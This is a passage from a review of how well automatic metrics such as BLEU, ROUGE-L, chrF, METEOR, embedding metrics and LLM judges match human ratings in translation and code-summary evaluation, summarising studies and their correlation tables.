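chrF was a little better than BLEU in two of the three years, and in 2014 it needed the heavier weight on recall to come out ahead. The correlations for single sentences were much lower. On the 2014 data, the average Kendall coefficient for chrF with β = 3 was 0.343 for translation into English and 0.331 for translation out of it. The second figure was the highest of any metric in the comparison, so even the best available score was a weak guide to the quality of one sentence.

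### Doubts among translation researchers

By 2006, BLEU was so well established that conference papers routinely claimed better translations based on a higher BLEU score, without showing any examples. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* that a higher score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

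They support their argument partly by counting the ways a translation can be reordered without lowering its score. Suppose a candidate has k words, and b pairs of neighbouring words match the reference. If we cut the candidate at every pair that doesn't match, we get k − b blocks. We can put these blocks in any order without losing a match, so at least (k − b)! orderings score as well as the original or better. One 18-word translation in their paper has 10 matching pairs, which gives 8 blocks and 40,320 orderings, most of them nonsense.

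This problem affects comments less because they are short. "Returns the last user with the given name", scored against "Returns the first user with the given name", has five matching word pairs, so it has only three blocks and six orderings. Callison-Burch and colleagues also point out that BLEU gives the same score whatever word stands in an unmatched position, and this does affect comments. "Returns the earliest user with the given name" is true, but it scores 59.5, the same as the false version with "last".

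They also found the problem in a 2005 competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. Human judges ranked one Arabic-to-English entry first, but BLEU ranked it sixth out of seven, even though each sentence had four reference translations. In one sentence the entry had "will not attend" and "interfering" where a reference had "would boycott" and "meddling", so it lost matches even though it kept the meaning. The entry was unusual because English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. BLEU explained 14 percent of the variation in the adequacy ratings (R² = 0.14) with this entry included and 87 percent without it. The other six systems were all statistical, had the same training data and in most cases had been tuned to raise BLEU.

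A second test compared Systran, a translation program based on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems. Callison-Burch and colleagues weakened one of the statistical systems by training it on 1/64 of the data, which brought its BLEU score down to just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran's quality.

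They still wanted to keep BLEU, because it is cheap and allows work that would be impossible with human raters. They considered it suitable for tracking changes to one system, tuning a system's settings and comparing systems that work in similar ways, but advised against using it to compare systems built on very different principles. This advice matters for code documentation because a model trained on comments from public repositories learns the phrasing of the people who wrote the references, while an LLM given only a general instruction may not use that phrasing. Comparing the two with BLEU is much like the comparison with Systran.

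Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter judged them by a standard from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure a stand-in such as viral load instead of the patient's health. On this standard a correlation of 0.85 or more is high, 0.70 to 0.85 is medium and anything lower is too weak to rely on. Most correlations were medium or high only when BLEU was used to compare whole translation systems. They were poor for single translations. For natural language generation (programs that write text from data or other non-text input), they were poor for both whole systems and single texts. The review had only six correlations for other kinds of system, of which five were low and one, from a study of summarisation, was high.

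Even for translation, the correlations were unstable. Across ten WMT competitions, BLEU's correlation with human rankings of German-to-English news translation ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013. For English-to-German, it ranged from −0.43 to 0.83. The languages and kind of text were the same each time, and the procedure was broadly the same, so a good result for BLEU on one dataset of code comments would not guarantee a good result on another. Only one of the 34 papers compared BLEU scores for whole systems with how well people performed a task using the text, and all of its correlations were low or negative.

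Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU for its original purpose, which is to reject bad ideas while developing translation systems, but not outside translation, for scoring single texts, or as the main evidence in a paper. Comment generation falls outside translation, and many papers on it also use BLEU as their main evidence.

Summarisation researchers found weaknesses in ROUGE too. Deutsch and colleagues found that ROUGE-1 correlated far less with human ratings of news summaries than in Lin's best results. Lin had already reported that ROUGE worked less well on summaries that each covered several articles, and suggested that the small number of rated summaries might be the cause.

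### What translation researchers recommend now

WMT also runs a competition for metrics. Its report *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, by Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022), has the subtitle "Stop Using BLEU". Professional translators and trained raters marked each error in a translation and graded its severity. A major error usually lowered the score by 5 points and a minor one by 1 point. Marking errors takes longer than giving an overall rating, but is more reliable when the translations are good.

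BLEU came last of the 13 metrics that use a reference, with an average rank of 5.31 over 201 comparisons. chrF averaged 4.70. MetricX XXL and COMET-22 led with 1.20 and 1.32. Both are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. Freitag and colleagues found that such networks led across news, social media, online shopping and chat. For the first time since the competition began in 2008, nobody entered a new metric based purely on shared words or characters.

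How far chrF fell behind in 2022 depends partly on how the organisers ranked the metrics. In 2021 they ranked them by how often each one put a pair of systems in the right order. Eight metrics tied for first place, including chrF but not COMET. The organisers changed the method for 2022 to separate the metrics better. They kept the pairwise test but gave it a quarter of the total weight, and the rest went to 200 other comparisons, including some that used scores for single segments (roughly sentences).

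LLMs now compete with the trained networks at judging translations. Lavie and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large LLMs were strong at judging whole systems, but that the standard metrics with references did better on single segments. Translation researchers still rely on people for a final verdict. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) gave an automatic ranking only until the human one was ready. One reason the automatic ranking was temporary is that some systems generate many translations and keep the one that a metric scores highest, which can inflate their scores on similar metrics.

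Code researchers can't simply adopt COMET or MetricX, because both were trained on ratings of translations. Robinson and Kummerfeld suggest that trained metrics do well in translation because that field has more and better human ratings to train them on.

### How code became a source language

Early programs for summarising code filled in templates or picked out important words from the code. Neural translation offered another method. A translation network learns from pairs of examples to turn one sequence of words into another, and the same kind of network can learn to write comments if each pair is a function and its comment. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) describes this step as reframing summarisation as a translation task.

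CODE-NN (2016), one of the first of these systems, learned to write the title of a question on the programming site Stack Overflow from the question's C# or SQL code. DeepCom (2018) wrote the first sentence of a Java method's documentation, and its developers explicitly treated this as a form of machine translation. Both teams reported BLEU scores, as translation researchers would have done. The versions of BLEU that Shi and colleagues call BLEU-CN and BLEU-DC are named after these two systems.

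Shared datasets then largely determined which metric researchers used. CodeSearchNet (2019) contains about two million functions with their documentation, in six programming languages. It was built to test code search, where a system has to find the function that fits a description. CodeXGLUE (2021), a collection of tests for models of code, reused a filtered part of CodeSearchNet for code summarisation and scored the results with smoothed BLEU. Researchers who wanted to compare a new system with earlier ones on CodeXGLUE therefore needed its BLEU score against a single docstring for each function.

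The references changed when these metrics moved from translation to code comments. NIST's translation tests had four references per sentence, so a candidate could match any of several acceptable wordings. WMT often has only one, but in 2022 professional translators wrote it for the test and were told not to start from machine output. Docstrings used as references were written for colleagues rather than for a test, and some are wrong or out of date. CODE-NN's test set included two extra human-written titles for some examples, to address the difficulty with single references. Most later datasets have no such extra references.

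The texts also became shorter. In a 30-word sentence, changing one word in the middle breaks four of the 27 four-word runs, so 85 percent still match. In an eight-word comment, changing the third word breaks three of the five runs, so only 40 percent match. Lin's results for ten-word summaries suggest that ROUGE-L can be used to rank systems even when texts are short. They are less encouraging for BLEU, since half of its weight is on runs of three and four words.

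Probably the most important difference from translation and summarisation is that the source is a program. A translator has to convey everything in the sentence, so two good translations have roughly the same content. A comment writer leaves out most of what the code does and chooses what to mention. For a function that retries a failed download, one good comment might explain the waiting time between attempts and another might explain why the server tends to fail, and the two could share almost no words. A news summariser also has to choose, but a news article already contains the words a summary is likely to use, whereas much of a function consists of symbols and keywords that no comment would repeat. In Reiter's terms, comment generation is closer to natural language generation, where BLEU did badly, than to translation.

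### Why researchers still use them

Farjana and colleagues reviewed 29 studies in which researchers prompted LLMs to summarise code, including a few on commit messages. Overlap metrics appeared in 22 of the studies. Only three used an embedding metric or a metric trained to judge meaning, and all three also reported overlap metrics. The review's table lists BLEU for all 22, ROUGE-L for 16 and chrF for 2. chrF's record in translation therefore matters less than BLEU's to the existing literature on code.

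The table lists no human or LLM evaluation for 14 of the 22 studies. Practice has changed little in newer work, with four of the seven studies from 2025 relying mainly on BLEU, ROUGE or METEOR. Robinson and Kummerfeld found a similar pattern in ten code summarisation papers from 2024. Six used only n-gram metrics, three added embedding metrics and one used only human evaluation.

One reason to keep the older metrics is that they cost less than LLM judges or human raters. BLEU runs on any laptop, and a developer can use it after every change to a system. Robinson and Kummerfeld paid 2.4 cents per summary for an LLM judge based on Claude and 1.2 cents for one based on GPT. At the higher price, scoring one system once on CodeXGLUE's 14,918 Python test functions would cost about $358, and a study with five systems and four prompts would cost over $7,000. Cost is not a good reason to choose the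 older metrics over embedding metrics, however. The best embedding metric that Robinson and Kummerfeld tested cost $0.000002 per summary, or about three cents for the whole test set, and others run locally without a fee.

A better argument for BLEU is that the same texts and settings give the same score on any machine and in any year. A commercial LLM can change or disappear, and its ratings can vary between runs. But a downloaded embedding model is nearly as stable as BLEU, so this too is mainly an argument against commercial models. Anyone can also check by hand why a candidate got its BLEU score.

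Finally, researchers who leave out BLEU can't compare a new system with the many earlier ones that have only BLEU scores. Farjana and colleagues attribute the metrics' popularity to this long-standing role and to how easy they are to compute. Because papers have used different versions of BLEU and different test data, the comparison is sound only if researchers obtain the older system's summaries and score them again with the same program. But researchers who have those summaries can also score them with any other metric.

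## Did the scores match human ratings before large language models?

The main studies comparing these metrics with programmers' ratings of code summaries appeared in 2021 and 2022. Small neural networks trained on pairs of functions and comments wrote the summaries, many of which were poor by today's standards. The better metrics' scores reflected large differences in quality between systems, but all the metrics were weak guides to the quality of a single summary.

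### How large a gap between two systems has to be

For *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks*, Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021) recruited 226 annotators, far more than the later studies. They included 87 graduate students, 61 academics and 48 professional developers. For each of 383 Java methods, the annotators rated the developer's own summary and five summaries generated by neural networks. Crupi and colleagues count 6,253 evaluations of 2,292 summaries in the dataset, or about 2.7 per summary. Annotators rated conciseness, fluency and content adequacy from 1 to 5 and gave an overall score from 0 to 100. According to *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022), which describes the method in detail, the study compared the metrics only with the overall score.

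Roy and colleagues wanted to know how far apart two systems' metric scores must be before people also see a difference. Their five real systems form only ten pairs, too few to answer this, so the researchers built synthetic systems from summaries that people had already rated. To make a system slightly better than network A, they replaced 1 percent of A's summaries, or about four of the 383, with summaries from other networks that described the same methods and had higher overall scores. Replacing more summaries produced a larger improvement. Adding 100 synthetic systems to the five real ones gave them 5,460 pairs without any new ratings.

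For each pair of systems, they tested whether the metric scores differed significantly and whether the human scores did. They then grouped the pairs by the size of the metric difference and counted Type I errors, where only the metric scores differed significantly, and Type II errors, where only the human scores did.

Roy and colleagues found that differences of less than 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100 were not statistically significant for any metric, and that differences of less than 2 points were unreliable as a substitute for human evaluation. For differences between 2 and 5 points, METEOR and chrF were highly reliable, but corpus-level BLEU remained unreliable. BLEU had the highest rate of Type I errors at every size of difference, so it was the metric most likely to show an improvement that people did not see. BERTScore, which compares words by the numerical vectors a neural network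 assigns them, did about as well as METEOR and chrF.

The 5,460 pairs carry less information than the same number of independent pairs would, because they all reuse the same summaries by the same five networks. The synthetic systems are also mixtures of networks trained on similar comments. The test therefore covers systems that write in much the same way, and it provides little evidence about a system with a different style.

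Crupi and colleagues criticised this dataset because its annotators agreed only weakly, with an alpha of about 0.2 for content adequacy. They also objected that the newest network dated from 2020, that all the methods were in Java, and that some summaries contained a placeholder for a word missing from the network's vocabulary.

Weak agreement matters less for whole systems than for single summaries, since each system's average draws on about a thousand ratings. It could still have affected the error counts. Noisy ratings make real differences harder to detect, and if a metric shows a real difference that the ratings don't, this counts as a Type I error. Noisy ratings also determined the choice of replacement summaries in the synthetic systems, so some were probably no better than the ones they replaced.

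### Rankings of real systems

Hu and colleagues compared metric scores with human ratings only on the output of real systems. They recruited 15 professional developers and nine graduate students to rate comments for 200 Java methods and commit messages (short notes that developers attach to code changes) for 200 changes. For each method or change, participants saw the human-written text and three generated texts without knowing which was which. Six participants rated each case on six qualities. The researchers then removed two participants' ratings of comments and three participants' ratings of commit messages because these people agreed poorly with the others.

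METEOR correlated most strongly with the ratings of content and usefulness, at about 0.7 by Pearson and 0.5 by Kendall, and BLEU correlated most weakly. The Kendall coefficients of the five metrics tested, which did not include chrF, ranged from 0.43 to 0.54. The raters' coefficients with each other on the same qualities were 0.66 to 0.72. All five metrics' correlations with the naturalness of comments were below 0.1.

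Hu and colleagues concluded that the metrics ranked systems differently from people. Their averages support this only in part:

| System | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L | Content adequacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comments* | | | | | |
| Re2Com | 21.1 | 16.0 | 36.2 | 3.21 | 2.80 |
| Hybrid-DeepCom | 21.0 | 15.9 | 33.1 | 2.57 | 2.26 |
| Code2Seq | 15.6 | 14.4 | 30.8 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| *Commit messages* | | | | | |
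| PtrGNCMsg | 12.3 | 11.9 | 24.5 | 2.66 | 2.42 |
| NNGen | 16.4 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 2.57 | 2.28 |
| NMT | 14.2 | 13.0 | 23.7 | 2.44 | 2.14 |

For comments, BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L ranked the three systems in the same order as the raters did for content and usefulness. The rankings from CIDEr and SPICE, two metrics devised for image captions, did not match the raters' order. SPICE ranked Code2Seq first, although people rated it far below the others. For commit messages, BLEU and METEOR ranked PtrGNCMsg last, although it was the raters' favourite. Its ability to copy words from the code change made its messages less fluent but, according to Hu and colleagues, helped it select the right content. Its lead over NNGen in the human ratings was only 0.09 on a five-point scale, so the reversal is not strong evidence against the metrics.

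The sizes of the gaps between systems matched human ratings less well. Re2Com and Hybrid-DeepCom were 0.05 BLEU points apart, but raters scored Re2Com 0.64 higher for adequacy. Nearly equal BLEU scores therefore don't show that two systems are equally good.

The table also suggests a problem with using the same 2-point threshold for every metric. The best and worst comment systems differed by 5.5 points in BLEU but only 1.6 in METEOR, even though the best system's adequacy rating was more than twice the worst's. Two points of METEOR can therefore represent a much larger difference in quality than two points of BLEU. This could partly explain why METEOR did better in Roy and colleagues' 2-to-5-point group, though it doesn't show that BLEU would do as well on an adjusted scale.

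METEOR's overall correlation of 0.7 also depends on comments that are easy to tell apart. Hu and colleagues grouped the comments into those rated 2 or lower, between 2 and 4, and 4 or higher. METEOR's correlation with usefulness was 0.35 in both the lowest and highest groups but 0.07 in the middle group, where BLEU reached 0.05 and ROUGE-L 0.01. Correlations usually fall when texts of similar quality are compared, but the near-zero values mean that the metrics hardly distinguished a mediocre comment from a fairly good one.

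Metric scores also tended to be either low or high, with ROUGE-L scores clustering around 0.2 and 0.9. A comment that scores 0.9 is almost a copy of its reference, and Hu and colleagues had excluded cases where raters considered the reference poor, so these near-copies were usually good comments. This probably raised the overall correlation. One exception was a Re2Com comment that scored 0.66 on ROUGE-L because it shared a six-word phrase with the reference, though all six developers who rated it found it of minimal use.

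### Similarity to the reference or quality

The thirty professional programmers in Haque and colleagues' survey rated both how good a summary was and how similar it was to the reference. All the generated summaries came from one network, attendgru. Haque and colleagues wanted to know whether an embedding metric would match the ratings better than word overlap does. SentenceBERT, the one they recommended, uses a neural network to turn each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

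cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The sentences "gracefully shutdown the application" and "exits the event", for example, have only "the" in common, so overlap metrics score them close to zero. An embedding metric can recognise that both describe stopping something. The Spearman correlations with the programmers' ratings were:

| Metric | Similarity | Accuracy | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
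| BLEU | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| METEOR | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

SentenceBERT clearly beat BLEU, but ROUGE-L came within 0.02 of SentenceBERT for both similarity and accuracy. All four metrics matched ratings of similarity much better than ratings of any aspect of quality. The survey covered only one system, so Haque and colleagues could not test how well the metrics rank systems. They advised researchers to keep reporting corpus-level BLEU for consistency with earlier work.

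In 2025, Robinson and Kummerfeld re-analysed these ratings and those of Roy and colleagues. They recalculated the metrics and added newer ones, including voyage-code-3 (a commercial embedding model for code) and SIDE (a network trained to evaluate Java summaries). They also tested LLM judges. The table gives Spearman correlations for single summaries. It includes a third dataset, from Gao and colleagues, in which ten developers rated 500 Java and 500 Python summaries.

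| Metric | Overall quality (Roy) | Similarity (Haque) | Accuracy (Haque) | Adequacy, Java (Gao) | Adequacy, Python (Gao) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| METEOR | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| SIDE | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| voyage-code-3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
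| Claude, with reference | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Claude, without reference | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The correlations of 0.21 to 0.31 with overall quality are weak. If scores and ratings are roughly normally distributed, a Spearman coefficient of 0.31 means that METEOR ranks about 60 percent of pairs of summaries in the same order as the raters. The figure for ROUGE-L is about 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

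The same metrics correlated about twice as strongly with ratings of similarity to the reference as with ratings of quality. Overlap metrics therefore measure likeness to the reference fairly well but are much weaker guides to quality. The relatively high correlations that Shi and colleagues found for BLEU also came from ratings of similarity.

The gap between the first two columns exaggerates this effect, because different people rated different summaries. Evtikhiev and colleagues cite an argument that a single text needs 15 ratings for a stable score. Each summary in Roy and colleagues' data has about three, from annotators who agreed weakly, while each similarity score in Haque and colleagues' data is the average of thirty ratings. Comparing the similarity and accuracy columns is fairer, because both come from the same programmers. METEOR's correlation falls from 0.75 to 0.47 between them,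 so most of the gap remains. Without a reference, Claude's correlation was instead higher for accuracy (0.69) than for similarity (0.61).

The ROUGE-L results call for some caution because Haque and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.80 with similarity, while Robinson and Kummerfeld got 0.47 from the same ratings. Both teams got 0.75 for METEOR, so the ratings are unlikely to be the cause. Haque and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.93 between METEOR and ROUGE-L scores. Given these two figures, ROUGE-L's correlation with similarity could be no lower than about 0.46. Because 0.47 is so close to that minimum, it suggests that the two teams calculated ROUGE-L differently. ROUGE-L's 0.21 for overall quality may therefore be too low as well.

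### When the reference is poor

In Haque and colleagues' survey, programmers rated the developers' own summaries, which served as references, as less accurate than the summaries generated by attendgru. On a scale where 1 is best and 3 means the rater disagreed that the summary was accurate, the references averaged 3.05 and attendgru's summaries averaged 2.64. The references did better on completeness, at 2.47 against 2.85. Haque and colleagues suggested that flaws in the references were probably why every metric did worse on accuracy and completeness than on similarity.

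Robinson and Kummerfeld tested this by grouping the summaries according to the quality of their references. With medium or good references, all the metrics correlated similarly with adequacy. With poor references, the correlations fell sharply for overlap and embedding metrics but not for LLM judges. Embeddings recognise paraphrases, but this doesn't help when the reference is wrong or leaves out the main point. An LLM judge can also check the summary against the code.

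The references were better in Hu and colleagues' study, where only 7.4 percent of the usefulness ratings for human-written comments were 1 or 2, compared with 18 percent for human-written commit messages. Poor references are therefore a more serious problem in some datasets than in others, and a metric that works with carefully selected references may fail with comments taken straight from GitHub.

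Good references don't guarantee that scores will match human ratings, though. Robinson and Kummerfeld's fourth dataset, by Su and colleagues, has references that programmers wrote individually to explain why a method exists in its project. Raters judged how well each summary explained this. BLEU's correlation with their ratings was 0.07, METEOR's was −0.09 and ROUGE-L's was 0.22. SIDE's was the highest, at 0.45. The dataset covers only 240 pairs of summaries, so these figures are imprecise. It is also the only one of the four with summaries by LLMs, so it is hard to tell whether the low correlations came from the unusual rating question or the newer systems.

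### How embeddings and LLM judges compared

Robinson and Kummerfeld used three LLMs released in 2024 as judges: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and OLMo 2. They prompted each model to act as a professional software engineer, read the function and the summary, set out its steps, and choose how strongly it agreed that the summary was accurate. Claude had the highest correlation with overall quality, at 0.47, and including the reference made no significant difference. GPT-4o reached 0.42 and OLMo 0.35. They had chosen the prompt by testing it on Claude, so this was not a fair comparison of the three models.

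Claude's advantage over voyage-code-3, which reached 0.43, was not statistically significant, but both were significantly better than BLEU. Robinson and Kummerfeld described BLEU as the best overlap metric for overall quality and used it in their significance tests, although METEOR had a higher correlation in their results. They did not test whether the newer methods' leads over METEOR, 0.12 for voyage-code-3 and 0.16 for Claude, were significant, so the evidence that these methods beat METEOR on overall quality is weaker.

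The judges could not easily separate one quality from another. When the prompt asked Claude only about unnecessary information, its answers correlated at 0.59 with human ratings of adequacy and only 0.35 with human ratings of conciseness. In one explanation, Claude marked a summary down for conciseness because it contained incorrect information.

Robinson and Kummerfeld also checked whether LLM judges favour their own summaries. None of the four datasets contained summaries by Claude, so the researchers generated some, and Claude gave 92.7 percent of them the highest possible rating. GPT-4o showed no such bias and ranked the systems based on GPT-4 lowest. Robinson and Kummerfeld recommended using an LLM judge together with an embedding metric during development, and human raters for the final evaluation.

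The best correlation with overall quality was 0.47. Because Roy and colleagues' annotators disagreed with one another, the highest correlation any metric could reach was about 0.65, assuming overall scores were as noisy as those for content adequacy. By that estimate, METEOR reached almost half of the maximum and Claude over 70 percent.

All these ratings record people's opinions of a summary, not whether it helped them with a task. Hu and colleagues mention one earlier experiment that did test comprehension, in which BLEU and ROUGE scores were unrelated to how well programmers understood the code.

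### Why a weak metric can still rank systems

Roy and colleagues found METEOR highly reliable for differences of 2 to 5 points, but in the same dataset its correlation with the quality of single summaries was only 0.31. Both results can be true because averaging over many summaries removes much of the random error.

Suppose a metric has a correlation of r = 0.3 with quality for single summaries. System B's summaries are better than system A's by half a standard deviation of quality. On average, the metric then puts B ahead by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 of a standard deviation of the metric's scores. For one summary from each system, the random part of the difference has a standard deviation of

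√(2 × (1 − r²)) = √(2 × 0.91) ≈ 1.35

The random part, 1.35, is nine times the expected lead, so the metric scores B's summary higher only about 54 percent of the time. Averaging over 383 summaries from each system shrinks the random part to 1.35/√383, or about 0.07, and the metric then scores B higher about 98 percent of the time. If B is better by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the figure drops to about 67 percent. Roy and colleagues likewise found that small differences were unreliable and larger ones became reliable.

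The favourable result for chrF also concerns whole systems, so it does not show that a high chrF score identifies a good docstring. The weak correlations that Hu and colleagues, Haque and colleagues, and Robinson and Kummerfeld found for single summaries do not contradict this result, because none of these studies tested chrF.

Corpus-level BLEU matched human ratings poorly even for whole systems. Robinson and Kummerfeld found that BLEU correlated with human ratings of single summaries nearly as well as METEOR did, but they used a version that scores each summary separately and averages the results for runs of one to four words. Corpus-level BLEU gives more weight to long summaries, which may account for some of the difference.

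Averaging over many summaries removes only errors that are unrelated to which system wrote them. Suppose the metric also undervalues B's style by 0.2 standard deviations, perhaps because B phrases things differently from the references. B's expected lead of 0.15 then becomes a deficit of 0.05, and B scores higher only about 23 percent of the time, even though it is the better system. With ten times as many summaries, this drops to about 1 percent, so a larger test set makes the problem worse. Callison-Burch and colleagues found such an error in translation, where BLEU undervalued a program based on hand-written rules. Roy and colleagues' synthetic systems could hardly reveal it, because they all combined summaries from the same five networks.

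Evtikhiev and colleagues' own experiment also favoured chrF, but it tested generated code rather than documentation. They had developers rate how helpful Python programs were for a given task, then compared the ratings with scores from six metrics, using synthetic systems as Roy and colleagues had. chrF and ROUGE-L performed best. On a dataset of mostly one-line solutions to Stack Overflow questions, no metric's scores were enough to tell with 95 percent certainty which system was better when they differed by less than 5 points. On a second dataset, of classes describing cards in a video game, a 2-point difference was enough. Most of the code in those classes is identical across cards, so a correct answer has to share many characters with the reference, while a good comment need not.

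## Do the scores match human ratings of documentation written by LLMs?

The main studies of LLM-written summaries reach conflicting results. Sun, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Source Code Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that overlap metrics agreed weakly with people and that GPT-4 agreed best. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, found that ROUGE-L and chrF++ agreed with people much better than any LLM judge they tried. Crupi and colleagues found fairly good agreement between people and GPT-4-turbo, but they did not test overlap metrics. The three teams set up their ratings differently:

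| | Sun and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Crupi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 150 | 50 | 198 |
| Authors of the summaries | 4 LLMs and the original developers | 12 LLMs | 5 LLMs and the original developers |
| Raters per summary | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Quality compared with the judges' scores | Overall quality | Overall quality | Content adequacy, conciseness, fluency and understandability |
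| Overlap metrics tested | BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L | BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L, chrF++ | None |

All the models are old by the standards of late 2026. Most date from 2023, and the newest, Qwen2.5-Coder in Wang and colleagues' study, came out in September 2024. Newer models probably differ less from one another in quality, and small differences are harder for any metric to detect.

### BLEU and ROUGE-L reversed the raters' ranking

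Sun and colleagues needed a trustworthy way to score summaries before they could compare ways of prompting LLMs. They took 50 functions each in Java, Python and C, and tested two fairly small models built for code (CodeLlama-Instruct and StarChat-β) and two general-purpose OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). Each model saw four examples of code with its comment, then wrote a short comment summarizing each function. Fifteen volunteers with over three years of development experience rated each model's summary and the reference from 1 to 5. The summaries were in mixed order, so the volunteers did not know which was the reference.

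The table lists the models in the volunteers' order of preference for each language. The last column gives GPT-4's ratings of the same five texts, also from 1 to 5.

| Model | Human rating | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Java* | | | | | |
| GPT-4 | 4.17 | 9.5 | 28.4 | 17.0 | 4.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.00 | 12.5 | 31.9 | 16.7 | 3.82 |
| CodeLlama | 3.93 | 13.0 | 32.2 | 17.9 | 3.64 |
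| StarChat-β | 3.18 | 19.0 | 38.4 | 18.2 | 2.50 |
| *Python* | | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.16 | 12.0 | 30.2 | 19.1 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | 4.06 | 14.1 | 35.4 | 20.9 | 4.16 |
| CodeLlama | 3.88 | 16.0 | 37.8 | 21.6 | 3.72 |
| StarChat-β | 3.14 | 18.4 | 38.0 | 17.6 | 2.42 |
| *C* | | | | | |
| GPT-4 | 4.25 | 10.1 | 28.6 | 16.2 | 4.36 |
| CodeLlama | 4.15 | 10.9 | 28.7 | 17.3 | 3.84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.06 | 12.1 | 29.8 | 16.0 | 3.66 |
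| StarChat-β | 3.49 | 15.6 | 32.8 | 15.6 | 2.62 |

BLEU and ROUGE-L rank the four models in the reverse of the human order in all three languages, so their system-level Spearman coefficient is −1 for each language. GPT-4's ratings match the human ranking exactly. METEOR's coefficient is −0.8 for Java, 0.2 for Python and 0.8 for C.

The perfect reversal is partly luck, because the top three models in each language are within 0.3 points of one another in human ratings and some of the ROUGE-L gaps are tiny. The result for StarChat-β is harder to attribute to luck. People rated it at least half a point below every other model in each language, yet it had the highest BLEU and ROUGE-L scores. On Java it beat GPT-4 by 9.5 BLEU points, far more than the 2-point minimum difference that Roy and colleagues suggested. That threshold doesn't prevent misleading comparisons when one model writes more like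 the references than another.

The ratings suggest that this happened because the references were mediocre, and a metric that rewards similarity to a mediocre reference will favour mediocre summaries. The volunteers rated the references 3.19 for Java, 3.56 for Python and 3.05 for C, below the top three models in each language. StarChat-β's summaries were closest to the references in wording, and for Java their rating was almost the same, at 3.18.

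GPT-4 judged some of its own summaries, but this probably didn't determine the result. Like the human raters, it rated its own summaries highest for Java and C and GPT-3.5's highest for Python. GPT-3.5, as a judge, also ranked the models in the same order as the human raters for every language.

Sun and colleagues also calculated Spearman correlations between the scores and human ratings of individual summaries, separately for each model and language. The coefficients for GPT-4's ratings were mostly between 0.28 and 0.65. BLEU's included −0.35 and 0.22, and ROUGE-L's included −0.18 and 0.37. METEOR did somewhat better, with one coefficient of 0.52, but others were close to zero. Each coefficient is based on only 50 summaries, so values between about −0.28 and 0.28 could easily be due to chance.

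The choice of metric also affected conclusions about prompts. Earlier studies that used overlap metrics found that putting example comments in the prompt improves the summaries. When GPT-4 scored the Java summaries, the examples slightly lowered the scores of three of the four models. GPT-3.5's score, for instance, fell from 3.90 to 3.73. Examples show a model how reference comments are worded, so they can raise an overlap score even when the summary does not improve. Only GPT-4 rated these summaries, though, so human raters might have disagreed.

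### ROUGE-L and chrF++ ahead of LLM judges

Wang and colleagues tested evaluation methods on three tasks: translating code between programming languages, generating code and summarising code. For summarisation, they took 50 functions from CodeXGLUE and had three models, drawn at random from twelve, summarise each one. All twelve models were built for code, had between 1.3 and 34 billion parameters, and came from the CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, MagiCoder, Codestral, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, CodeGeeX4 and Qwen2.5-Coder families.

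Two people scored each summary from 1 to 5 for consistency with the code and for readability, then gave an overall score. The table shows how the average overall scores correlated with the scores from several automatic methods.

| Method | Spearman | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| chrF++ | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| METEOR | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| MoverScore (embedding metric) | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
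| GPT-4o as judge | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| BERTScore (embedding metric) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| BLEU | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 as judge | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite as judge | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.15 |

Direct evidence on chrF for code documentation is rare. Farjana and colleagues' review includes two studies with chrF scores, and neither collected human ratings.

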